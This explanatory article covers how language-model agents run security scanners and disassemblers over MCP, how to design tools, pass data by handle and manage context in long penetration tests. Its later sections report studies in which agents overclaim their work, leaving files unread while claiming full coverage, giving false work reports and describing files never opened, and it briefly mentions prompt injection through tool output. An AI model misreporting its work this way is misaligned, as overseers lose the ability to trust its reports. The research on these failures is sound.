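# Using language-model agents to operate security tools, call undocumented web APIs and decode layered data

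## How a language model comes to operate a security tool

A language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot scan a network, open a file or send a web request on its own. In a language-model agent, an ordinary program called the orchestrator runs the model in a loop. The orchestrator gives the model descriptions of the available tools, carries out the action the model selects, and returns the output so that the model can select the next action. The loop continues until the model reaches an answer or something stops the run. Security testers and malware analysts now use such agents to run scanners and disassemblers, write code for undocumented web interfaces, and undo layers of encoding in files and messages.

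### One turn of the loop

A turn begins when the orchestrator sends the model the user's task and a tool schema for each tool. A tool schema is a machine-readable description that gives the tool's name, a sentence or two on its purpose, and its arguments with their types. The model replies either in prose or with a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and gives values for its arguments. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026), a study of security flaws in such tools, represents a call as C = ⟨T, {a₁ = v₁, …, aₙ = vₙ}⟩, where T is the tool, each a is an argument and each v is the value the model gives it.

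A tool call is only text in an agreed format. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never executes anything itself. The orchestrator reads the name and arguments from the call, runs the matching code and sends the output back in a new request, together with the original task and the model's earlier replies. The model sees the tool's schema and result but never its code. If the model replies with another call, the orchestrator runs that too. Any other reply, such as a final answer or a refusal, ends the loop. For web search and some code execution, Anthropic instead runs the loop on its own servers, and the user's program mostly just reads the outcome.

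Each new request must include the history because the model has no memory between requests. When Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, connected models to a disassembler, the requests grew quickly because every follow-up query contained the tool descriptions, the instructions and earlier output, which could include the full text of a decompiled function. All of this must fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). An analysis can also take many turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, carried out 161 tasks in 18 minutes to work through a small malware sample from its entry point.

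The tool `zap_version` is a harmless example. It belongs to ZAP, an open-source scanner for web applications, takes no arguments and returns ZAP's version number. The call and result below follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a program offer tools to any compatible orchestrator. They are written in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The example omits some required metadata, and the version number is only illustrative.

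```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "zap_version", "arguments": {} }
}
```

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "2.17.0" }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The `id` ties the reply to the request, and the model reads the text inside `content`. The model does not have to write this exact JSON, because the orchestrator translates between MCP and each model provider's own format for tool calls. In Anthropic's format, a call consists of an identifier, a tool name and an input object, according to the company's *Handle tool calls*.

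*Kali & LLM* (2026), a guide from the makers of Kali Linux, a Linux distribution for security testing, follows a real scan step by step. The orchestrator was a chat application on a Mac, the model ran in the cloud, and the scanner Nmap ran on a separate Kali machine. The user asked in plain English for a port scan of scanme.nmap.org, a host that the Nmap project keeps online for practice. The application asked the user for permission. The log on the Kali machine then shows the command `nmap -sV scanme.nmap.org` and a reply 14 seconds later. The user had not asked for `-sV`, an option that makes Nmap identify the software behind each open port. Either the model or the tool's developer chose it, and the log does not show which. A tester who reads only the request therefore does not know what traffic will reach the target.

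### The Model Context Protocol

Before 2023, developers who wanted a model to operate a program had to search the model's prose for something that looked like a command. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to recognise when a task needed a function and to answer with JSON that fitted the function's definition. The announcement also warned that untrusted text in a tool's output could instruct the model to take unintended actions, a problem now called prompt injection.

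With function calling alone, each application needed its own connector to each tool, so ten applications and twenty tools could need 200 connectors. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024) offered a common protocol, MCP, that each application and each tool needs to support only once. A program that offers tools over MCP is a tool server, and MCP's documents call the orchestrator's side of the connection the "client". The protocol spread quickly. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the current version on 28 July 2026, reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits.

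MCP defines how the orchestrator and tool server exchange messages. All messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, an older convention for calling functions in another program (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The orchestrator sends `tools/list` to fetch the schemas and `tools/call` to invoke a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also specifies how results carry text, images or structured data, and distinguishes protocol errors from execution errors. A model can seldom fix a protocol error, such as one caused by an unknown tool name. If a value is out of range, the tool server returns an execution error, which the orchestrator should pass back to the model so that it can correct the argument and try again.

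The July 2026 version also removed protocol-level sessions, so each request is now independent. A server that has to keep state between requests, such as an open browser or a half-finished scan, returns an identifier that the model includes in later calls. ZAP's tool server works the same way. When the agent starts a spider, a program that follows links to map a website, the server returns an identifier such as `spider-1`, which the agent can use to check progress or stop the job.

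The tool's author is responsible for everything behind this interface, including what the tool does, how much of the job one call covers, how the tool is described, and whether the code matches that description. The specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, but the message format cannot enforce this. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call.

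Ananto and colleagues tested 3,405 tools on 273 open-source MCP servers and verified security bugs in 343 of the tools, about one in ten, spread over 118 servers. In a typical bug, the description limits a tool to files in one folder, but the code opens files anywhere and returns normally, without crashing. A call can match its schema and still do harm, because the schema may require only that an argument be a string.

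### Which tools agents now operate

Security tools began to appear as MCP servers in early 2025, and reverse-engineering tools were among the first. *GhidraMCP* (2025), which reached version 1.0 on 24 March, let an agent decompile and rename functions in Ghidra, a free disassembler and decompiler. A disassembler turns a program's machine code into readable instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs something like source code. In *Will you add ZAP MCP server?*, posted ten days after that release, forum user zinw elzl (2025) pointed ZAP's developers to GhidraMCP as the example to follow.

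Hex-Rays, which makes the commercial disassembler IDA Pro, now has an official server. According to Hex-Rays' *Agentic IDA with idalib*, the server can attach to a file that the analyst already has open or start IDA in the background without a window. The same page describes how an agent can work without a tool server by writing a Python script against IDA's programming library, running it on the file and reading the output.

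Testers can inspect or change web traffic with a proxy, a program that sits between a browser and a website. PortSwigger's *MCP Server* (2025) connects agents to Burp Suite, a widely used proxy. The version of 24 June 2025 included automatic installation for Claude Desktop.

The scanner ZAP followed in April 2026 with an alpha release of its server, which had 14 tools that deliberately covered only a small part of what the scanner can do (ZAP, 2026). Some only look up a version or a scan's progress, while `zap_start_active_scan` sends test attacks to the target. In August the project added the reverse connection, a chat panel inside the scanner where a model of the user's choice can call ZAP's tools directly (ZAP, 2026).

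Malware analysts can connect an agent to many tools at once. REMnux is a Linux toolkit with more than 200 analysis tools. *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux*, by the toolkit's creator, Zeltser, describes a server that connects an agent to these tools and adds practitioners' knowledge. One call to `analyze_file` at standard depth runs about 16 tools on a Windows program. The server also adds context to their findings. For example, when a tool flags the function `GetProcAddress` as suspicious, the server adds a note that most Windows programs import it, including harmless ones.

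### Web requests, APIs and session credentials

A web request is a message from one program, often a browser, to a server. It starts with a method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit something) and an address, followed by header lines with further details and sometimes a body of data. The server replies with a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page, and usually content.

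An API, or application programming interface, is a set of requests and replies through which one program uses another. A web API typically returns data for software to process, rather than a page laid out for a person to read. An MCP server is also an API. ZAP (2026) calls such servers "a new kind of API", and the ZAP scanner can now check them for weaknesses as it does other web interfaces. Many websites also rely on undocumented APIs, which their own pages and apps call but which the owner has not published for anyone else. To use one, a developer needs an API client, which is code that sends the right requests and reads the replies.

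Web servers handle each request separately, so a site needs a way to recognise a user who has already logged in. After login it issues a session credential, which is a cookie or token that the browser sends with later requests to show that the user has logged in. Anyone who copies a working credential can often act as that user until it expires, without knowing the password. An agent that reads recorded web traffic may therefore see credentials that still give access to someone's account.

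### Encoding, compression, encryption and hashing

Four operations account for much of the unreadable data that testers and analysts meet.

Encoding rewrites data by a public rule that anyone can reverse without a key. In Base64, for example, "ZAP" becomes "WkFQ". Compression shortens data by exploiting repetition and other patterns, and if it is lossless, the matching program can restore every byte. Encryption uses a key to turn data into a form that should be unreadable without the right key. Hashing computes a fixed-length fingerprint from data of any length, and with a good hash function there is no practical way to recover the data from the fingerprint.

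People easily mistake encoding for encryption. An example in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification includes a state token that begins "eyJsb2NhdGlvbiI6" and looks like a secret. It is Base64, and the part shown decodes to JSON that gives the location as New York. MCP also sends images as Base64, because JSON carries only text. Hashes serve mostly to identify files. Cisco Talos, for example, published the 64-digit hash of the malware it studied so that other analysts can check that they have the same file.

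### What authorisation covers

A port scan sends the same packets whoever orders it, and the agent loop works the same way whatever the purpose. An intruder can install the same scanner and connect the same kind of model as a tester. A tool server may not identify who is using it. According to ZAP's *MCP Integration Add-on*, exposing the add-on's server to a network gives anyone who can reach the port full control of the scanner, including the traffic it has intercepted.

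Permission separates a penetration tester from an intruder. Bishop Fox's *Using MCP Agents for Penetration Testing* describes commissioned work in which agents helped to find two leaks of personal information, totalling more than 12 million records. The firm says its testers would have found both leaks without the agents, but in days rather than hours. Without the clients' permission, the same requests could have been a crime. A malware analyst works on a copy of the file inside an isolated machine that the analyst controls, so permission becomes an issue only when the file contains the address of a live server, which belongs to someone else.

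Written authorisation records what a system's owner has agreed to. A useful authorisation names the domains, network addresses and accounts the tester may touch, the actions the tester may take, the dates, and a person to call if something breaks. It must come from someone entitled to give it, so a company cannot on its own authorise an attack on its hosting provider. The systems and actions it lists are the scope.

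Using an agent can send a client's data to the company that runs the model, and older agreements may not cover whether this is allowed. Zeltser points out that a malware sample can stay on the analysis machine while strings from it, which may include victims' information, go to an outside provider. For internal cloud accounts, Bishop Fox advises testers to check with the client, who may prefer to provide access to its own model. The firm also expects its testers to take responsibility for every command the agent runs, even on a read-only account. It tells the agent in the prompt not to send destructive requests, but considers that instruction unreliable and recommends enforcing the limit with separate rules in the testing proxy.

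## Designing the tools the agent will call

A developer can give an agent access to a security program such as the scanner Nmap through a general command line, where the model writes every option itself, or through a tool that runs one fixed scan and accepts only a target address. The choice affects both how often the agent succeeds and what traffic reaches the target.

### A command shell or wrapped tools

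A command shell runs programs from typed commands and can feed one program's output into the next. An agent whose only tool is a shell can use any program on the machine. A wrapped tool does one job. Its developer writes code that accepts a few arguments from the agent, fills in the remaining options and runs the underlying program.

Models are trained on many shell commands, and a single line can search a ten-megabyte log and return only the number of matches. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which presents a programming framework for agents, attributes the popularity of command-line tools to this ability to filter and combine output in code. By contrast, the full result of an ordinary MCP call goes into the context window.

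Wrapping command-line tools makes the agent's behaviour more predictable. Bishop Fox prefers to give the model a tool described as a scan of all TCP ports, with settings its testers have chosen, so that the scan does not depend on the model including `-Pn`. That option makes Nmap scan a machine even if it does not answer an initial probe. Without it, Nmap skips live servers whose firewalls drop the probe, and the agent may conclude that nothing is there. A fixed argument is also easier to check against the scope than a free-form command, which can hide a target address inside a variable or a script.

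A wrapper can also keep an agent from misreading exit codes, the numbers programs return when they finish. Zero usually means success, but many malware-analysis tools return another number when they have found something, so a successful detection would look like a crash to an agent using a generic shell. Zeltser therefore built the REMnux server to interpret the codes tool by tool.

The best controlled comparison comes from programming. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with either a shell alone or a shell plus seven wrapped tools for reading, editing and searching files and fetching web pages. The models worked on 500 faults in real software projects (SWE-Bench Verified) and 89 command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1). The table gives the share of tasks solved. The numbers in the Nemotron names are parameter counts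 in billions.

| Model | Software faults, wrapped tools | Software faults, shell only | Command-line tasks, wrapped tools | Command-line tasks, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest model often called tools from its training that were unavailable in the shell-only setting, which ended 66% of its command-line runs. The largest model did slightly better with only the shell, and its cost per task fell by about half on software faults and by 30% on command-line tasks. However, it solved only five more of the 89 command-line tasks with the shell than with the wrapped tools, which is not a statistically significant difference. Mistral did better with the shell on one benchmark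 and with the wrapped tools on the other, so the kind of task matters as well as the strength of the model. Some of the wrapped tools' benefit may come from the automatic checks on edited code that were included with them.

Adding specialized tools to a shell does not save tokens with every model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with a single shell tool and 1.3 million in a system that added tools for reading, searching and editing. GLM-5.3 used about the same number in both. The shell-only system also stopped every command after 30 seconds. That limit would cut short many port scans, so a developer who adapts a coding agent for security work has to check its time limits first.

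None of these tasks involved a live target. For security work, it is reasonable to provide dedicated tools for anything that sends traffic to someone else's system and let the agent improvise in the shell only on files inside an isolated machine. Zeltser's server provides `analyze_file` for routine work and `run_tool` for any other command.

### Many tools or few

Every tool schema takes up space in the context window. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes 58 tools from five workplace services, whose schemas fill about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked anything. Schemas vary in length, and Anthropic's tool search documentation puts 50 tools at only 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. According to the same documentation, models choose tools less accurately once more than 30 to 50 are loaded. Typical mistakes are picking the wrong tool or filling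 in the wrong argument, especially when two names look alike, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

The simplest approach is to build fewer, more useful tools. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends starting with a few that match frequent tasks. For example, a `search_logs` tool that returns matching lines with some context is more useful to an agent than a `read_logs` tool that returns everything and leaves the model to find the relevant lines.

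Some security toolsets cannot shrink that far because analysts need rare tools for rare files. The orchestrator can hold back most schemas and give the model a search tool that fetches the few it needs. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer model gained less because it was already more accurate with the full list. Both models date from 2025, so current models may handle longer lists than the documentation suggests. Search adds a step, and it can miss a tool whose description lacks the words the model searches for. Anthropic advises keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded.

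### Small steps or one composite tool

A composite tool carries out several operations in one call. Suppose an agent has found the web address of a suspicious file and needs to check whether VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus products, has a record of it. With separate tools, the agent downloads the file with one, computes its hash with a second and looks up the hash with a third. The model has to copy the 64-digit hash from one result into the next call. A composite tool takes the address, does all three jobs and returns the verdicts.

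*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) has a design rule that a routine sequence of steps should run inside one tool if it would otherwise force the model to handle a long random-looking string. The system looks for malware in packages on PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install software. Malicious packages often hide a small program that decodes or decrypts a second one, which may then download a third.

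CHASE divides the work among several agents. A supervisor agent reads the source code, writes a plan and revises it as results arrive. One worker agent decodes and decrypts hidden code and runs fragments in isolation, while another fetches remote files and checks addresses. Each worker has only the three or so tools its job needs. Ordinary code stores the findings in a central record and gives each worker only what it needs for its next task, instead of having the agents share one growing conversation. This limits how far one agent's mistake can spread.

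In one case, a package launched PowerShell, the Windows command shell, with a Base64-encoded command. The supervisor sent the command to the decoding worker, which found a Dropbox address inside. The supervisor then dropped a planned step and asked the web worker about the address, which seven antivirus vendors had flagged as malicious.

Toda and Mori ran CHASE on 3,000 packages, using small open models on a single graphics processor. It flagged 492 of 500 malicious packages (98.4% recall). They counted the other eight as misses because the analyses exceeded the 20-minute limit, but CHASE completed all eight correctly within two more attempts. Of the 2,475 harmless packages it finished analyzing on the first attempt, CHASE flagged two (0.08%). The median analysis took about 4.5 minutes. On the same packages, the rule-based scanner GuardDog caught 85.4% of the malware and raised 206 false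 alarms.

The test set was easier than a registry would be, because one package in six was malicious. If the true share were one in a thousand, the same rates would give about 81 false alarms for every 98 detections, so nearly half the flagged packages would be harmless. Toda and Mori therefore propose CHASE as a second stage behind faster scanners. CHASE also reads only the installation script, the package's main file and the files that the main file imports. Earlier research found that 87.6% of malicious packages start their attack at installation or import, so CHASE may miss the rest.

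These results are for the whole system and do not isolate the effect of the composite tool. In another test, a single agent with all the tools and one long set of instructions lost focus and took unplanned actions, but that comparison covered only a few packages and changed the instructions, the number of agents and the number of tools together.

Composite tools also have drawbacks. A call that bundles a download with a lookup contacts an outside server even if the analyst wanted only the lookup. If an unusual file makes the second of five operations fail, the agent cannot fix that operation unless it can also call each one separately. Composite tools therefore suit sequences that hardly vary. Bishop Fox goes further for network tests by having ordinary code discover hosts, identify their services and look for misconfigurations. The model starts work only after it has that first report.

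### Why models should not copy hashes and keys

A model copies a string by predicting it piece by piece, whereas a program moves it directly. In ordinary prose, the surrounding words make most errors unlikely or easy to notice, but in a hash every digit is as plausible as any other. If a small model copied each digit correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, about 6% of its 64-digit hashes would contain a mistake.

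One wrong digit in a hash is hard to spot because the result still looks like a hash. VirusTotal would find no record of it, and the agent could report that nobody has seen the file before. A wrong digit in a decryption key usually produces an error or garbled output, and the agent may conclude that it chose the wrong algorithm.

This argument applies less to hashes now that models are stronger. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to copy strings of various lengths, with 50 trials for each length and type. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, but when copying long runs of one letter they often wrote far too many or stopped early.

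A likely explanation is that models copy by finding an earlier place where the last few characters occurred and continuing with whatever came next. Those characters usually occur only once in a random string, but they match everywhere in a run of zeros, so the model loses track of its position. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Accuracy on deliberately repetitive strings that used only two symbols fell with length, often to well below 50%. In a separate test with strings of 1,000 symbols, errors increased with repetition.

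Security data contains a lot of repetition. Program files include blocks of zeros as padding, and Base64 encodes every three zero bytes as "AAAA", so an encoded file can contain thousands of identical letters in a row. A leading model would probably copy a hash correctly but could still corrupt the file it belongs to when copying it. The small models that make cheap bulk analysis possible may miscopy both.

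### Passing a handle and letting code move the bytes

The remedy is to keep the data outside the model and give the model a short name for it. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) describes the two options with terms from programming. In pass-by-copy, the program writes the whole object into the prompt as text, so larger objects make the prompt longer. In pass-by-reference, the model receives an identifier a few digits long, whatever the object's size, and inspects only the parts it needs.

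*Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025) applies this to existing tools without rewriting them. A wrapper around each tool stores large results outside the context window and returns a short path. When the model uses that path as an argument, the wrapper fetches the stored value and passes it to the tool.

When tools pass data by handle, the model can choose every step without typing any of the data. Suppose a script contains a Base64 block of 48,212 characters. An extraction tool saves the block and returns the handle `artifact-3` with a short preview. The model calls a decoding tool with that handle and the word `base64`, and the tool decodes the block and stores the resulting 36,159 bytes as `artifact-4`. The model then calls a reputation-check tool with `artifact-4`, and that tool computes the hash and sends the query. If the final report needs the hash, code inserts it from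 the stored record.

An agent that writes scripts can keep data out of its context window by referring to it through file names and variables. When Anthropic let Claude call tools from code, which kept intermediate results out of context, average token use on complex research tasks fell from 43,588 to 27,297. The method suits data that a program can process without the model reading it. But the model may have to read a suspicious document to judge it, so the agent also needs a way to open a chosen part of a stored file.

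*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) requires that handles stay valid after a restart and that concurrent calls write to separate files, so that one call cannot overwrite another's evidence. Handles must also not let the model read outside its authorised scope, so a handle such as `artifact-3`, which the server looks up in its own list, is safer than an arbitrary file path.

Short, meaningful names also help the model pick the right item. Anthropic found that Claude retrieved items more precisely when developers replaced long random identifiers with readable names or even plain numbers. A 36-character random string used as a handle would bring back the copying problem.

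### Raw or structured output

Raw output is the text a program would show a human user. It preserves everything, and models can often interpret the output of common tools such as Nmap because they learned the format in training. Structured output puts selected facts into named fields, such as `port`, `state` and `service`. It is shorter, and both the model and any script it writes can look up a value by its field name. But someone has to choose which facts to include, and a parser written for normal results may drop an unusual warning that is the most important part of the output.

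A developer can have the tool return structured fields and save the raw text under a handle. The agent then starts from the fields, and a human reviewer can check them against the original. The REMnux server does something similar when output exceeds about 32 kilobytes, returning a summary with the main findings and saving the rest to files.

A tool can also let the model choose how much detail to receive. In an example from Anthropic, a Slack tool has an argument that can be set to `concise` or `detailed`. The concise reply took 72 tokens and the detailed one 206, mainly because the latter included identifiers that some later calls need. In either format, the tool should indicate when it has truncated its output. Otherwise, an agent that receives the first 100 of 3,000 open ports will report only 100.

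### What an error message should say

An agent's next action depends on the text a tool returns, so an error message works as an instruction for the next attempt. Suppose the decoding tool receives data in the URL-safe variant of Base64, which uses a hyphen where standard Base64 uses a plus sign. `Error: decode failed` doesn't identify the fault, so the model may guess at a fix or repeat the same call. A better message would be `Invalid standard Base64: "-" at character 212. This character occurs in the URL-safe variant; use encoding "base64url". No output written.` This identifies the fault and its position, offers a permitted correction, and confirms that no partial file exists.

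The tool's message must also distinguish a failed search from one that found nothing. If the tool returns an empty list both when VirusTotal has no record of a file and when VirusTotal does not respond, the agent may treat a network fault as evidence that the file is unknown. If an action is blocked because it is out of scope, the message should state that the action is not allowed and should not suggest a workaround.

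Even good messages do not stop every loop. In Fan and colleagues' coding study, after five identical calls in a row the orchestrator prompted the model to change its approach, and after eight identical failures it ended the run.

### Two schemas for one decoding tool

The first version below is valid but poor.

```json
{
  "name": "decode",
  "description": "Decodes data.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
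    "properties": {
      "data": { "type": "string" },
      "type": { "type": "string" },
      "opts": { "type": "string" }
    }
  }
}
```

The model has to copy the whole input into the `data` argument. `type` could mean the encoding or the kind of file, and the definition doesn't specify whether to write "base64", "Base64" or "b64". `opts` is unexplained, and an empty call is valid because no argument is required. The description doesn't specify whether the tool also decrypts data or runs what it finds.

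```json
{
  "name": "decode_artifact",
  "description": "Removes one layer of encoding from a stored artifact and saves the result as a new artifact. Returns the new handle, its size in bytes, the detected file type and a preview of at most 64 bytes. Does not decrypt, run the content or use the network. On failure, saves nothing and reports the first invalid character.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
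    "properties": {
      "artifact_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^artifact-[0-9]+$",
        "description": "Handle from an earlier result, for example artifact-3. Do not paste the data itself."
      },
      "encoding": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["base64", "base64url", "hex", "percent"],
        "description": "The encoding to remove. For several layers, call the tool once per layer."
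      }
    },
    "required": ["artifact_id", "encoding"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

In the second version, the model chooses from four encodings and identifies the data by a handle. The server can reject anything else before it accesses a file. The description also specifies the format of the result, which an agent needs to write code that uses the tool.

A schema shows which calls are valid but not always which are sensible. For tools with many optional arguments, Anthropic recommends adding one to five sample calls. In its internal tests, such samples raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%. The decoding tool hardly needs samples because it has only two simple arguments.

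### How much the orchestrator and better tools contribute

The same model with the same tools can perform differently under another orchestrator, which controls how the tools are presented, how much history is kept and when the run stops. Gerard, Zeghaider and Guo (2026), in *Determinants and Limits of LLM Security-Tool Orchestration*, examined this with HexStrike-AI, an open-source system that offers agents more than 150 security tools over MCP. They used 86 challenges from picoCTF, a competition in which students solve security puzzles to recover a hidden string. They ran each challenge under each of three rules about which tools the agent could use, with each of three combinations of model and orchestrator, for a total of 774 trials.

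Two of the combinations used the same DeepSeek model with different orchestrators ("clients" in the paper), and one solved 2.1 times as many challenges as the other. A benchmark score for "DeepSeek with HexStrike-AI" therefore means little without the name of the orchestrator.

Gerard and colleagues showed this effect for only one model, and results from programming suggest that its size varies widely. Papers in that field call the orchestrator and its tools the "harness" or "scaffold". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 the range is only 73.2% to 77.6%, although it combines scores from two models. With GPT-5.5, *Harness or Model?* (2026) reports a difference of 1.25 percentage points between harnesses on a private set of coding tasks, or 0.6 points if timeouts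 and similar outcomes count as failures. The orchestrator seems to matter less with stronger models, at least in programming. A 2.1-fold gap is large enough to justify testing a second orchestrator, but it should not be expected in general.

After the first round, Gerard and colleagues studied the failures, repaired existing tools, added eleven new ones and changed the agent's behaviour. They then re-ran the failed trials. The overall solve rate rose from 55.4% to 72.0%, a gain of about 128 of the 774 trials. They attribute the remaining failures to the model's reasoning or the test environment rather than to missing tools.

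The design of the second round inflates this gain. Successful trials kept their result, so the success rate could rise but not fall, and a repair that broke a previously solved challenge would not show up. Some failed trials would also have succeeded on a second try without any repair. The paper reports a significant improvement in every configuration under McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes from failure to success with the number in the other direction. Here the second number had to be zero, so eleven new successes, whatever their cause, are enough for p < 0.001 in the exact form of the test.

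The paper's stability check, 60 runs on 20 cases, tested whether luck could explain the new successes. In 17 cases every repeat gave the same verdict, so 3 of the 20 (15%) were unstable. If the same share of the roughly 345 failed trials were unstable, luck could account for about 50 of the 128 new successes. The repairs therefore probably helped, but 20 cases give only a rough estimate, and the true unstable share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

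The authors acknowledge that they tuned the repairs on the same 86 challenges they used to measure them, and stability does not answer this objection. A tool built to solve one failed challenge may not help with any others. When Anthropic tuned its internal tools, it measured the results on tasks it had kept out of the tuning. The same safeguard for HexStrike-AI would require running every challenge in a new set both with and without the repairs.

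## Keeping evidence and cost under control in a long run

Handles keep large files out of the context window, but in a long test the model still has to read many smaller results. Directory listings, page source, command output and logs accumulate in the conversation, so each request costs more than the last, and the window eventually fills up.

### Signs of a full context window

A single tool result can fill an agent's context window. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source penetration-testing systems against the same practice targets and reviewed the logs by hand. In one run, the agent used a fuzzer, a program that sends a target many varied inputs, and the fuzzer's unfiltered output overflowed the context window.

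The window can also fill gradually, without any error. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe a scan from their own tests whose final report contradicted evidence the agent had recorded three phases earlier and described files it had never opened. The agent had worked in a single long session, and by the reporting phase the early evidence was no longer in its window. A model cannot detect such a loss because it cannot distinguish text that has dropped out of the window from text that never existed.

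These symptoms do not prove that the window was full. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models review tasks whose files all fitted in the window. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete reviews they either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap. A file that the agent never opened cannot have dropped out of its window, so a full window explains the contradicted evidence in Noumi and colleagues' scan better than it explains the invented descriptions. A developer can check the orchestrator's log for the size of each request and for any call that opened the file.

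### How many phases fit

Noumi and colleagues treat a run as a series of phases, such as mapping a website, scanning it and testing a suspected flaw. Let W be the size of the context window, w₀ the fixed prefix of instructions and tool schemas, and δ the number of tokens each phase adds. If the oldest text drops out first, the number of phases that fit is:

n = (W − w₀) / δ

A 200,000-token window with a 12,000-token prefix leaves 188,000 tokens for the run. At 28,000 tokens per phase, that is enough for about 6.7 phases, so the record of the first phase starts to drop out during the seventh. By phase 20, the agent can see only the last six phases, or 30% of the run.

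If each phase instead leaves a 1,500-token summary, n is 188,000 / 1,500, or about 125. Shortening the record this much allows nearly 19 times as many phases, whereas doubling the window only roughly doubles the number. The table uses the same formula to give n for larger windows.

| Context window | Phases that fit, full output | Phases that fit, summaries only |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens | 6.7 | 125 |
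| 400,000 tokens | 13.9 | 259 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 35.3 | 659 |

These figures are model predictions, not measurements. Real phases vary in size, and many orchestrators summarise old text instead of dropping it. The summary column allots no space to the agent's own reasoning, and it counts a phase as kept even if the summary omits a fact that matters later. A window of 200,000 tokens is also small by current standards. The four models in Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had windows of 400,000 to about a million tokens, so a ten-phase test might fit in any of them without special treatment.

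Summaries reduce cost even when the full history fits in the context window. After six phases, each request in the single long session includes about 168,000 tokens of earlier work, compared with 9,000 if the agent keeps only summaries.

### Sub-agents, evidence files and summaries

In Noumi and colleagues' design, a main agent plans the run, and a short-lived sub-agent carries out each phase in a context window of its own. (They call the main agent the "orchestrator", but it is a model, not the program that runs the loop.)

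Suppose the next phase is to test the search page of an online shop. The main agent starts a sub-agent and gives it the task, the target and the handles of any earlier evidence it needs. The sub-agent runs its tools, and ordinary code saves each raw result to a file. When the sub-agent has finished, it writes a short summary in a fixed format, and code checks that the format is valid. The main agent reads only this summary, which might look like this:

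```json
{
  "phase": "search-page",
  "status": "partial",
  "findings": [
    {
      "claim": "The page returns the search term unescaped",
      "evidence": "artifact-17",
      "lines": "212-219"
    }
  ],
  "not_done": ["sort parameter: tool reached its time limit"]
}
```

The `evidence` field lets the main agent or a human reviewer reopen the original file. The main agent should read only the lines it needs, or send a new sub-agent to read the file, because loading whole files would bring back the 28,000 tokens per phase.

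The summary lists unfinished work separately because agents often overstate what they have done. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. When a claim points to a file, whoever verifies the finding can start there, though the claim may still be false.

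A sub-agent sometimes ends normally without writing its summary. If nothing checks for this, the next phase skips a whole class of vulnerability and the result looks clean. Noumi and colleagues therefore have ordinary code write an empty record with an error note whenever the summary is missing.

Saved evidence helps only if the agent reads it. One system in Peng and colleagues' comparison gave its agent a notebook. The agent wrote in it often, but the logs showed it reading the notes back only twice, and one of those times they misled it into repeating a failed line of attack. Another system automatically inserted the important notes into every request, and its agent used them to combine several vulnerabilities in one attack. The systems differed in other ways too, but the logs suggest that an orchestrator should supply key findings itself instead of relying on the model to look them up.

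The same applies to the rules of the engagement. In one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the rules and the tenth omitted 1.9, although the prompt had asked for constraints to be kept. Summaries tend to keep what the agent needs to continue, which doesn't include knowing what it must not do. The orchestrator should therefore copy the scope and the client's restrictions word for word into each new context. Even then, code outside the model has to enforce them.

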